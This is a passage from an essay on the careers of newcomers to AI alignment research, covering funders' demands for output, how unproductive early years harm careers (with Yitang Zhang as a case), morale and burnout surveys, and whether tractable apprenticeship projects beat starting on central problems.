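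According to MIT News, the study tracked the work, through 2006, of 73 scientists whom HHMI began supporting between 1993 and 1995. Because these scientists were already well regarded, the researchers compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects, rather than with average NIH grant-holders. They gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the HHMI group, and compared how each group's work changed over time.

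HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 39 per cent relative to the prizewinners, and the number that reached the most-cited 1 per cent by about 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists were also more likely to take up new topics, as measured by the keywords attached to their articles. They had more flops as well, as one would expect of people taking larger risks.

This was not a randomised experiment, so HHMI may have spotted promise that the researchers could not see in the scientists' records. It also gave its investigators prestige and generous money, which may have helped as much as its patience. The study is good evidence that able scientists can use freedom well, but it isn't clear how much of the effect would remain for a beginner on a modest stipend.

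A bigger obstacle to copying HHMI is that its scientists had already shown what they could do. HHMI could be lenient about the next few years' results because it had selected its scientists strictly. An alignment funder has to choose among newcomers, and their publication records are one of the few things it can judge them by. If it gives long grants only to people with papers, it will mostly exclude those who began on the central problems.

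### Why funders ask for output

Funders still have good reasons to ask for results. A researcher's sense that she is making progress is unreliable, as Gillen found when he built small models of his ideas. Writing up her idea for a stranger forces her to state assumptions that she and her mentor no longer notice, and she or a reader may then find that one is false.

Asking for output also protects money that could have gone to somebody else. A funder who accepts "the problem is hard" as an explanation for a year without output has to accept it from everyone, including people who are confused or have stopped working. Altair, who runs Dovetail, thought he had seen people keep attracting funds while using them poorly. A grant-maker can't rule that out by being patient, and a researcher may not know that she is using her funding poorly.

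A funder can get these benefits without demanding a conference paper. Of the 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes who answered a survey in 2024, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since their fellowship, and MATS reported that LessWrong posts were the most common form. A newcomer can write a post about why three proposals for ELK fail, even if she has no proposal of her own. The post will show whether she understands the problem, and people who disagree with her mentor can criticise it.

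The requirement is the main safeguard against self-deception on hard problems, but it does harm when the funder cares whether there is a result and cares little what it is, because it then gives researchers a reason to avoid those problems. A newcomer who wants another grant from such a funder should choose Bob's project, and a mentor who cares about her prospects should advise her to. Short deadlines make this worse.

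### What funders ask for now

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Dovetail's first round, no longer accepts applications. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces the Transformative AI Fund as its replacement. In early 2025 the old fund had returned to fixed application rounds, with decisions about six weeks after the deadline, partly in the hope of giving donors clearer feedback on what their money achieved.

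The new fund accepts applications at any time from individuals and from new and existing organisations, and it concentrates on early-stage projects. Such projects can't be expected to have results yet, which helps someone starting on a central problem. But EA Funds also promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why, and a grant for a new way of testing models is easier to explain to donors than one for a second year of looking for the right definition of a goal. The fund's seed grant of about $1 million would pay the 2023 MATS stipend to 69 people for three months, or to five people for three years, if it were spent on nothing else.

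The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much larger and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the round, gives guidance on its priorities. Applicants are guaranteed consideration only if they first receive a preliminary award called a Speculation Grant. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. That figure leaves out applicants who were refused a Speculation Grant, so it is not an acceptance rate.

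MATS, which pays for its own extensions, asks for research potential. All three funders give their assessors considerable discretion, and a researcher without publications can apply to any of them. In practice, her chances depend on whether the assessors can follow her reasoning, and perhaps on whether they already believe her problem is central.

### Longer grants and better readers

One remedy is to lengthen the grant. A year gives a newcomer time to learn the background, fail at something and try again before having to justify herself. It also spares her from reapplying every few months, which one MATS alumnus found so stressful that they no longer wanted to work that way. But at the invented rates above, even a strong researcher has a 61 per cent chance of ending the year with no legible result, so a funder who lengthens the grant and then applies the old test will still drop most of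 the people the change was meant to protect.

The funder could instead have someone judge her reasoning. Suppose a reviewer reads her notes, talks to her for an hour, and calls 60 per cent of strong researchers promising and 30 per cent of weak ones. Even with judgment this weak, an unfavourable verdict multiplies the odds that she is strong by 40/70, or 0.57, about the same as 17 months without results. Two unfavourable verdicts from independent reviewers give a factor of 0.33, the same as failing to finish the tractable project.

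Independent verdicts are hard to get. If two reviewers both learned the subject from an applicant's mentor, the second review adds little to the first, and both reviewers may approve of her mainly because she agrees with them. Reviewers from a rival school might reject her because she disagrees with them. Few people understand the central problems of alignment well enough to judge work on them, and spending an hour with each of 2,200 applicants would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

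Tests and ratings might save some of that time, but MATS has had only modest success with them. It gave about 400 empirical-track applicants a test of "research taste". MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the first part of the test improved predictions of which applicants mentors would choose, but by an amount small enough to be chance. Mentors' choices are also only a rough guide to who will do good research. When mentors rated fellows during the programme, MATS found that their four separate scores rose and fell together, mostly reflecting a single overall impression. Mentors may therefore be unable to rate a fellow's reasoning separately from her results.

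A funder could probably do the most good by paying for early criticism. It might fund a newcomer for a year on condition that every three months she writes a few pages on what she tried and why it failed, and discusses them with someone outside her mentor's circle. She would not need a positive result to pass, but she would have to show that she had learned something from the failures. The MIRI team got this kind of criticism from Buck Shlegeris, but only late in its project.

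## What happens to careers after an unproductive start

When a newcomer's grant ends without a result, her next application is weaker. If it fails, she has less time, money and help to produce a result before applying again.

### How one blank year leads to another

A student who spends a year training probes may finish with a paper, while an equally able student who spends it looking for a definition of honest reporting may not. The first student's mentor can write that she noticed her probe was picking up sentence length, fixed the data and finished on time. The second student's mentor may think just as highly of her, but he can only write that she asks good questions and sees quickly why proposals fail. An assessor can check the first letter against the paper but has to take the second on trust, and dozens of other mentors have also told him that their students are promising.

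The probe student is therefore more likely to get a place, especially where selectors score publications, as MATS does. The place gives her a stipend, a mentor and colleagues, which help her write a second paper. If the other student is refused, she has to do her research in the evenings or live on savings. A year later the gap between their records has widened, even if their relative ability has not changed.

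A researcher can recover from an unproductive start. If assessors care mostly about recent work, one good project in her second year would close much of the gap with her peers, provided she can stay in the field long enough to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant with a paper has a 50 per cent chance of a place in each application round, and an applicant without one has a 20 per cent chance.

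| Rounds she can afford to wait | No place in any round, with a paper | No place in any round, without a paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |

A newcomer with no paper who can keep applying for three rounds has about the same chance of getting back in as one with a paper who can apply in only one round. The table probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because it treats the rounds as independent. If several assessors turn an applicant down for the same reason, the next may well do so too.

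### Who can afford to wait

After an unproductive start, researchers who have savings or can live with their parents can keep applying for more rounds. Someone whose visa depends on a post or a university place may have to leave the country when the fellowship ends, even if she has savings. Someone who left university to work on alignment has only an unfinished degree and a year of notes to show employers outside the field. Established researchers get the benefit of the doubt after an unproductive year because of their earlier work, which newcomers don't have. The same person may well have several of these problems at once.

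A mentor risks less than the junior researcher he advises. If the project fails, he loses the hours he put in and perhaps some standing with funders, but he keeps his post and his earlier papers. If he steers ten students toward the central problem and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, he has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one succeed, though each student still has a 95 per cent chance of failing. He can sincerely think the odds are reasonable because they are reasonable for him.

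### Where fellows go

*Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* describes 647 LinkedIn profiles, collected by hand in 2026, of people who had taken part in nine AI safety and governance fellowships. The compiler chose programmes that seemed likely to lead straight to a job. MATS accounts for 218 of the profiles and GovAI, a governance programme, for 118. In the preliminary results, about 80 per cent of alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits.

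That figure is encouraging, but the compiler calls it directional. It came from a quick exercise that used AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide what counted as AI safety. The profiles also cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which the compiler estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. One commenter noted that MATS claims 446 alumni, about twice as many as the dataset contains, and suspected that many of the missing alumni had left the field and no longer found it useful to list MATS on their profiles.

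The missing people could change the answer a great deal. If the profiles cover half the alumni and 80 per cent of that half are still in the field, the true share is between 40 per cent, if all the missing alumni have left, and 90 per cent, if none have. If the profiles cover a third, the range is 27 to 93 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but people whose fellowship led nowhere have the least reason to advertise it. MATS's own alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 has the same problem. 123 people chose to answer it, and MATS describes it as heavily skewed toward the engaged and successful. Lucassen avoided people out of embarrassment during his bad autumn after MIRI, and someone in that state probably doesn't fill in alumni surveys.

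The dataset can't show what the fellowships caused either, because it has no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend. The compiler lists this as the hardest open question and was looking for collaborators on it. The published analysis also doesn't separate theory from empirical work, or fellows who finished something from those who didn't. "Still in AI safety" is also a generous test here, because most of the MIRI team would pass it even though most of them left the central problem.

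The figures on repeat fellowships are more informative about people who need a second chance. Seventy-two people, or 11 per cent, did another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset. The share was 7 per cent for MATS and 20 per cent for ERA, which seems to lead into other programmes. The compiler thought this looked inefficient, while a commenter compared it to an undergraduate doing several internships. For a newcomer with no results to show, another fellowship may be the best option available, since it comes with a mentor and a new project. It may also just postpone the problem by three months. Another commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the money, which can't be determined from the profiles.

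### Jobs for conceptual researchers

An earlier survey, in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that 49 per cent of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Independent work suits some people, but it usually means living on grants or savings and repeatedly seeking funding for the next few months. Neither category separates conceptual from empirical researchers.

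One respondent described working with the agent foundations team at MIRI, long the best-known employer for that kind of research. MIRI parted ways with the team in 2024, as it turned to policy and public communication. When an empirical group closes, its members can apply to AI companies, testing organisations, university laboratories and software firms outside the field. Agent foundations researchers have far fewer places to use their skills. Benson-Tilsen warned his readers about this shortage of posts. A newcomer with no results has to compete for them with experienced researchers who have just lost their jobs.

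### Yitang Zhang

The mathematician Yitang Zhang's career is a well-documented example of how long the damage from an unproductive start can last. He finished his doctorate at Purdue University in 1991, spent most of the following decade outside academic posts, and became famous in 2013 for a theorem about prime numbers. People usually tell the story as proof that persistence is rewarded. It also looks like a warning against assigning students problems that are too hard, but only if someone assigned Zhang his doctoral problem.

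Someone else chose Zhang's field. He had specialised in number theory at Peking University, but *The Pursuit of Beauty* (Wilkinson, 2015) reports him as saying that the university's president made him change to algebraic geometry: "He forced me." *The Legendary Life of Hermit Mathematician Zhang Yitang* (Shen and Xu, 2021) says that he had already found a prospective supervisor in number theory abroad, but his department wanted people trained in a subject that China lacked. It recommended him instead to T. T. Moh, an algebraic geometer at Purdue.

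According to Shen and Xu, Zhang chose the problem himself and Moh agreed with some reluctance. The Jacobian conjecture was one of Moh's specialities, and Wilkinson describes Zhang as eager to work on it. So Zhang's case is not an example of a mentor steering a student toward a very hard problem, though what happened to him afterwards could also happen to a student who was steered.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Mathematicians thought the conjecture was well beyond a graduate student, and one described it to Wilkinson as a "disaster problem". For his thesis, Zhang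 attempted a weaker statement that the conjecture implies. He wasn't satisfied with the results and didn't publish them.

He therefore looked for work with no papers and no letter from his adviser. Zhang says in a documentary that Moh never wrote him one, and Moh has written that Zhang never asked (Quanta Magazine, 2015). Both may be right, since Zhang admits that he was shy and did little to make himself known. Moh told Wilkinson that he "was not the happiest" when Zhang announced his return to number theory, although he believed students had a right to change fields. Moh said in an essay, quoted in The EDU Ledger's *Zhang's Career Adds Up to Amazing*, that he had been sure Zhang could not survive a life of tenure and promotions and should be left to fly.

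When Nautilus asked Zhang what had stopped him from finding work, he mentioned the job market first and the missing letters second. Shen and Xu also blame the market, which was flooded with scientists leaving Eastern Europe and the collapsing Soviet Union. The hard thesis problem was one of several causes, and it hurt him mainly by leaving him with nothing else to show when the other things went wrong.

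Yitang Zhang kept the books for a friend's Subway franchise in Kentucky, sometimes helped at the till, and read mathematics journals in the university library. In 1999 old friends from Peking University got him a temporary job teaching calculus at the University of New Hampshire. Two years later he published a paper in the *Duke Mathematical Journal*. The head of department, Kenneth Appel, who had helped prove the four-colour theorem, wanted to promote him because of it, but colleagues objected. Yang reports in *张益唐 天才的野心* (roughly, "Yitang Zhang: A Genius's Ambition") that when Zhang's wife complained, the university told her he had too few papers. A decade after his doctorate, the years without publications still counted against him, even though he now had a good paper.

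Zhang's obscurity and an earlier mistake nearly counted against his famous theorem too. He proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart, the first finite limit proved without relying on unproved assumptions. When he sent the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2013, an early reader warned the editor that Zhang had once posted a paper that was wrong. Henryk Iwaniec, one of the referees, told Wilkinson that he had considered putting the paper off because its author was unknown. Once he and a colleague read it properly, they recommended it within weeks.

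Zhang's theorem won recognition within three weeks because the problem was famous. Number theorists had agreed for decades on what would count as progress, and a referee could check the proof line by line. A newcomer who finally found the right definition of honest reporting would probably wait longer, because she would have to persuade people that it was right, and some of them would think she had been working on the wrong problem.

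Zhang's success also had little to do with his thesis. It came in the field he had originally wanted to study. His hardships did not train him for it either, and he has said he would have done just as well if an institution had taken him in early on. In Yang's article, Chen Dayue, head of Peking University's mathematics school, also mentions a less celebrated number theorist who studied under the same supervisor as Zhang, did good early work, and then had no further breakthrough. That colleague is still an associate professor and rarely appears in the department, but the post is secure, which is more than most researchers have after a failed gamble. Yang's article makes the same contrast with Andrew Wiles, who already had tenure when he began his eight years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

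In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found using the AI model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, but it shows that the general conjecture is false. Anyone who had tried to prove the general conjecture would have failed however able they were, and an employer looking at the empty record in 1991 had no way of knowing that.

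### Risky topics in science at large

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied whether risky research usually benefits a scientist's career. They used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals that researchers had studied together, then sorted papers by whether they added new chemicals and links or revisited known ones. Innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited. But the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish, so a scientist who cared only about her career would usually be better off staying with known links. Scientists who later won major prizes had taken this risk more often.

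The abstracts come only from published papers, so the researchers had to infer the risk of failure rather than count failures. The prizewinners also don't show how the average scientist who takes such risks fares, since the study selected them because they had won.

Even successful risky research may take years to be recognised. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), studied research articles from 2001 across all disciplines. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 per cent in the long run, but less likely to be among the top-cited in their first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A newcomer applying for her next post a year after publishing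 such a paper would be assessed before it was likely to be highly cited.

Neither study measured whether a problem was central. A paper can cite an unusual combination of journals without mattering to anyone, and some central problems are decades old. The scientists in both studies had also published something, which many newcomers to the central problems have not. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that the ordinary rewards of science already compensate people for taking risks.

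### When the gamble is cheap, and for whom

Defenders of steering can answer that researchers should take risks while they are young. A 23-year-old with a computer science degree and a standing offer from a software firm loses roughly a year's salary and some seniority if she spends a year without producing results. She has no mortgage or children, as she may at 40. If she makes no progress on the central problem, she can write software or move to empirical safety work, as several of the MIRI team did, and some of what she learned may help her there. The advice may be reasonable for her, provided she knows her odds of success.

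A fallback career is less useful to someone who won't take it. Zhang's friends thought he could easily have gone into computing, and most of the Chinese students around him at Purdue went into that or finance. He instead kept the books in a sandwich shop and read number theory. A mentor who selects for obsession with the central problem is probably selecting people like him, who will go without a research post for longer than their prospects justify. Returning to academia is also harder than returning to software, because doctoral programmes ask for letters and evidence of research, and changing topic has its own drawbacks.

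The other defence is the earlier argument that, for the field, one success in fifty would outweigh the forty-nine failures. An individual newcomer is unlikely to see it that way unless she entered the field to reduce the danger rather than to have a career. Many newcomers did enter for that reason, and they may accept the odds willingly. But they still have to pay rent, and some have to extend a visa. If the gamble succeeds, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

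Many newcomers did enter the field because they care whether alignment is solved, and they may willingly accept the risk of failure. But caring doesn't pay the rent or extend a visa, and if their research succeeds, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

The field could cover part of the loss. A funder might promise anyone who spends a year on a central problem six more months of pay to finish something tractable before applying elsewhere. At the $4,800 a month that MATS paid its fellows in 2023, this would come to $28,800 a person, or about $1.4 million for the forty-nine. That is more than the Transformative AI Fund's entire seed grant, but a small expense if the defenders are right about what the fiftieth person is worth. Without such support, the forty-nine bear the loss themselves, and it takes up the largest share of what they have for those with the least money.

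## Discouragement and despair

Some newcomers who make no progress on a central problem also become miserable. People in AI safety often attribute this to the prospect of catastrophe, but it may have other causes, which need different kinds of help.

### Three sources of low morale

Failing at a problem that nobody can solve is discouraging in itself. A mathematician who has spent four years on a famous conjecture may dread sitting down at her desk, even though she has a permanent post and expects no disaster. Fear of disaster and insecure work can each cause distress on their own too. An engineer who is good at her job and secure in it may lie awake because she believes AI will probably kill her children. A historian on her fourth one-year contract may finish everything she starts and still be worn out by not knowing where she will live next autumn.

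An easier project would help the mathematician but not the historian, who needs a longer contract. Neither would help the engineer much. A self-help guide, *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, suggests looking for the cause by comparing when the depression began with when each possible cause did. If someone thought for years that AI safety was unlikely to succeed and felt fine, her present depression probably comes from something else. She could also check whether her mood fell when her project stalled or when her grant was about to end. But this works badly for someone who read the arguments for catastrophe, left a secure job and started on her first hard problem all within a few months.

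### How steering joins them

Suppose a student has spent eight months looking for a definition of honest reporting and has found nothing. In most fields she could turn to a smaller question and still feel useful. But her mentor has taught her that only the central problem matters, so she believes that if this project fails, she will have contributed nothing.

A junior researcher who makes no progress on a central problem can't tell whether the problem or her own ability is to blame. If her mentor chose her because he thinks few people can do this work, she was probably flattered at first but may now conclude that she isn't one of them.

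A junior researcher's failure can then make her more afraid. If somebody has to solve the problem before very capable AI arrives, her bad months look like a sign that nobody will manage it in time. This fear makes it harder to stop, because stopping feels like desertion. Meanwhile her money is running out, and she has learned to look down on the steady job that would relieve that worry.

Spencer Greenberg, who has co-written a book on self-improvement techniques, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that he thinks people tend to become depressed when they feel they can't produce anything of value, though he said not everyone shares this view. He compared it to being trapped in a cave with enough to eat and drink but nothing worth doing. A student who believes that only one problem is worth working on, and that she can't do it, is in much the same position.

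The chain can break at several points. A student who privately thinks her mentor is wrong about other people's work can still turn to that work, and one who enjoys the research, as Gillen did at MIRI, may not mind the lack of results. How often the whole chain occurs is unknown.

### What people in the field report

In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Igor Ivanov (2023) draws on his work as a psychotherapist for people in the field and illustrates each issue with a short portrait. Dmitry, an undergraduate, thinks about AI safety all the time, burns out, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work on it. Ezra has done machine-learning research at university but finds everyone in the field so talented that he hardly dares to apply. When he does, every organisation rejects him, and he takes a job elsewhere to pay his bills.

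None of the six has failed at a central problem, although Ezra's self-doubt and need for money would fit someone who had. The portraits also come from one therapist, who mostly sees people already looking for help. One reader who doesn't work in AI safety replied that they recognised nearly all of the problems in themselves. Ivanov answered that the problems aren't unique to the field, but that he sees them far more often in clients who work in it.

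Some of the other replies bear more directly on the effects of steering. A newcomer said that since nobody has a great solution to alignment, critics can easily attack any piece of work, whereas people in other fields can feel useful without doing anything groundbreaking. The newcomer had not yet shared any ideas publicly, and so was predicting the effect of such criticism, but had already found the community much less supportive than other technical fields. A second commenter knew people who wondered whether to attempt anything because they saw themselves as "probable dead weights". A third wrote that critics on LessWrong often call almost every approach to alignment useless at best, and admitted writing many such criticisms. These replies are also testimony from a few people who chose to comment.

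Greenberg's team has since surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but the median respondent ticked six psychological difficulties from a list. Fifty-two per cent said these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

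| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Twice as many respondents doubted themselves as felt hopeless or depressed, so despair about the future is probably not the whole explanation. The sample is small, and people who find the work hard may have been more likely to respond. The published results also don't report AI separately from the other causes, or central problems separately from tractable ones.

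Some respondents said that their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem they feared, and a couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg thinks the feeling of doing something worthwhile is a critical part of hope. This favours bringing people into the field, and perhaps steering them too, since a student may feel better working on the problem she thinks matters most. But the relief depends on believing that the work helps, and that belief is hard to sustain after eight months without a result. The therapists the interviewer consulted said that some people become hopeless as they realise the problem is harder than they thought.

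*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) adds testimony from a summer residency at Constellation, an office shared by many AI safety organisations. One resident arrived well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to join the field, but burned out quickly and moved back toward a more conventional career. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stepping away. Several residents also complained of unclear expectations and poor communication from senior colleagues, which are ordinary management problems. According to the post, other high-pressure fields may produce many of the same patterns.

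In an online discussion of Greenberg's survey, Zsolt Kelly Bene put more weight on job insecurity, which he thinks is much like that of postdoctoral researchers. If insecurity explains much of the distress, better jobs would help everyone at once, whereas individual support costs more as the number of people grows. The survey can't show how much of the distress comes from the jobs and how much from the subject.

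### Giving up a goal and finding another

In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003) studied how people respond when they can't reach a goal they care about. They distinguished letting go of the goal from taking up a new one, and a person can do either without the other. They gave 115 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University a questionnaire about both tendencies and about well-being. Students who let go more easily reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems. Students who readily took up new goals reported the same, along with a stronger sense of purpose.

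Taking up new goals went with much lower stress among students who found it hard to let go of old ones, but made no clear difference among those who let go easily. Wrosch and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mood of 62 young adults in Montreal. Among 58 older adults, however, those who gave up goals easily but didn't find new ones were the worst off. The researchers suggest that young people can bear to be without a goal for a while because they expect to find another.

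If this carries over to research, a second project would most help the newcomer who can't bring herself to drop the central problem, and she could start it without dropping the problem first. Someone who gives up the problem but still believes that nothing else matters and that little time is left may lack a young person's usual confidence that something else will come along. In that respect she may be more like the older adults, though this is only a guess.

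Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of the Antecedents and Outcomes of Goal Adjustment*, combined 235 studies and found smaller effects. Letting go of goals correlated at −0.12 with distress and had no clear relation to positive well-being. Taking up new goals correlated at −0.21 with distress and 0.26 with well-being. They rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because so many studies measured everything at one time. Well-being may also affect how people adjust their goals. Haase and colleagues (2021) found that people with higher well-being later became better at taking up new goals, but not at letting old ones go. So a student who is already miserable may find it hard to start something new.

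None of this shows when a student should stop. Riddell told Curtin University that the next question for research was when people should stick with a goal and when they should change course, without giving up too early.

### Doctoral students and their supervisors

Doctoral students also spend years on uncertain research under one senior person. Levecque, Anseel and colleagues (*Work Organization and Mental Health Problems in PhD Students*, 2017) surveyed 3,659 PhD students in Flanders with a 12-symptom questionnaire. They judged 32 per cent to be at risk of having or developing a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression. That rate was higher than among highly educated people in the general population, highly educated employees or students in higher education.

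In the survey, the factors associated with students' mental health included their supervisor's leadership style, job demands, how much control they had over their work, and how they saw careers outside academia. These are only associations, and a depressed student may judge her supervisor more harshly. Still, they give some reason to think that a mentor's manner and a student's view of careers outside academia both matter.

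Neither Wrosch and colleagues nor Levecque and colleagues tested the choice of research problem.

### Honesty and false reassurance

Defenders of steering can reply that a mentor owes newcomers the truth. If he thinks the central problem is extremely hard and most other projects won't help, he shouldn't hide that to keep them cheerful. A student who spends three years on a project has good reason to be angry if she learns that her mentor thought it was useless all along.

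False reassurance can also make people feel worse. Ivanov also portrays Bella, whose therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational. She becomes more anxious because now even her therapist doesn't understand her. Greenberg similarly told 80,000 Hours that therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a fear, but someone who works on existential risk has usually done so already and concluded that the danger is real.

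This is a good argument against pretending, but an honest mentor also admits what he doesn't know. He can't be sure that the problem is central, since other experienced researchers disagree. He usually can't tell from a few months without results whether a student lacks ability, and he should tell her so before she concludes that she does. He should also distinguish "this project won't make advanced AI safe" from "this project is worthless", because a project that won't make AI safe may still teach her something or get her a job. Greenberg tells people who are certain of doom that they are overconfident, and that even a small chance of success gives them something to work for. A mentor can say that sincerely even if he is very pessimistic.

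### What a mentor can do

When the student and her mentor set a deadline at the start, they should also agree on what she will do if she stops. Otherwise she may have to choose between a hopeless project and nothing at all, when she is least able to think of something new. At the deadline, he will also have to tell her plainly if the problem doesn't suit her. Riddell and colleagues found that people were more likely to let a goal go after negative feedback about whether it suited them, and less likely to after general negative feedback. The first finding rests on three studies and the second on two, so they are only a hint. But general disapproval also lowers a student's confidence without telling her what to change.

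An agreed exit won't help much if students are ashamed to use it. Benson-Tilsen gives his readers permission to decline the work, and a mentor can give the same permission to someone who has already begun. The mentor makes it believable by writing good references for students who have left and staying in touch with them. He should also accept "I was unhappy" as a sufficient reason for leaving. If he treats it as a rationalisation, a student who wants his good opinion will hide her unhappiness until she can't work.

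A mentor who thinks other people's work is useless will find it harder to avoid contempt for it. He can still explain why he thinks a project will fail, and name a competent person who disagrees, without sneering at the people working on it. Students also notice how he reacts when they disappoint him. Soares's visible distress made members of his team reluctant to raise questions, although he hadn't meant to discourage them.

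A second project gives the student something that can go well while the main one is stuck. If her mentor has spent six months calling such projects worthless and then suggests one, she will think he has given up on her. He would do better to offer one to every newcomer at the start. A second project takes time away from the central problem, but half a day a week might be enough to give her a regular sense of finishing something.

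These measures mainly help with the discouragement of failing. They don't solve a student's money problems or make AI less dangerous. A student may also hide her low mood from a mentor who will later write her reference, so a fellowship should give her someone else to tell, such as a research manager with no say in her next grant. If she has stopped sleeping or seeing her friends, she needs a doctor or therapist, preferably one who won't start by arguing with her about AI.

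## Whether tractable projects are the better apprenticeship

A mentor could accept everything the defenders of steering say about the central problem and still tell a newcomer to start elsewhere. He might give her an apprenticeship project, a tractable project she takes on mainly to learn how to do research, and expect her to move to the central problem when she is ready. The obvious risk is drift, in which people who start on tractable work never move on to the problem they meant to work on.

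### Four kinds of advice

Senior mathematicians often tell students to start small. In *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, Terence Tao (2007) told his graduate students that one has to "cut one's teeth" on the unglamorous parts of a field before one has any chance with its famous problems. He thinks the cult of the lone genius does harm, because nobody can produce rare inspirations on demand. Some students who try become obsessed with big problems, some lose their scepticism about their own work, and some get too discouraged to carry on.

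Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave newcomers similar advice in 2025. He advised them to spend at most a month on the basics, then do mini-projects of one to five days to practise the skills on which they can get quick feedback, and only then work up to full projects. But Nanda is preparing people for interpretability itself, not for a later move to a different problem.

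Soares and Benson-Tilsen are among those who advise beginning with the central problem, though Benson-Tilsen attaches conditions. Wentworth gave a version of this advice in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), where he wrote that the most important advice for one additional researcher was probably to tackle the "Hamming problems". The name refers to Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In a 1986 talk, however, Hamming said that time travel and teleportation were not important problems, whatever their consequences, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. By that standard, a central problem that gives a newcomer nowhere to start would not count as important, at least for her.

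By 2024 Wentworth was putting more weight on years of technical study beforehand. He wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that making any headway requires roughly a "physics postdoc" level, and he thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, no longer guarantees it. He means skill rather than credentials, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself.

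A junior researcher can also combine tractable projects with work on the central problems. Benson-Tilsen suggests doing some legible work on the side, and Hamming kept Friday afternoons for large questions while doing ordinary research the rest of the week. A mentor could choose any split between these two.

### Whether the skills carry over

Tao points readers to the early publications of today's great mathematicians as evidence for starting small. This evidence is subject to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by the people who succeeded with it. If 95 of every 100 mathematicians begin with unglamorous problems, then about 95 of every 100 great mathematicians will have begun that way too, even if it made no difference. To learn whether starting small helps, we would need to know what happened to the few who went straight for a famous problem, many of whom probably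 left no early publications.

Andrew Wiles is the natural example of a successful apprenticeship. He had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since he was ten, but at Cambridge in the 1970s he put it aside and worked on elliptic curves with his supervisor, John Coates. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Wiles, by then an expert on them, went back to it. Nobody knew when he chose his doctoral topic that it would lead back to the theorem. Other students must have put aside a famous problem at the same age, specialised in something that turned out to be unrelated, and never gone back, but nobody tells their stories.

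*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) provides better evidence because it includes less famous people. It followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and compared the students of mentors who would later win a scientific prize with matched students whose mentors would not. The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. The ones who did best studied original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentor. Brian Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that a student who uses the mentor's "special sauce" to become a "mini-me" still does well, but does even better by applying it to something new.

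This suggests that students learn something from a good mentor that they can use on other topics, which is what an apprenticeship needs. It isn't proof, because matching can only balance what the records contain. An unusually able student may both attract a better mentor and be more willing to choose her own topic. Students who tried something original and got nowhere are also hard to find in such data, because an original topic is visible only once the student publishes on it. And the new topics were mostly within ordinary science, where people broadly agree on what counts as a result, so moving between them is a smaller change than moving from probes to a question that nobody has managed to define.

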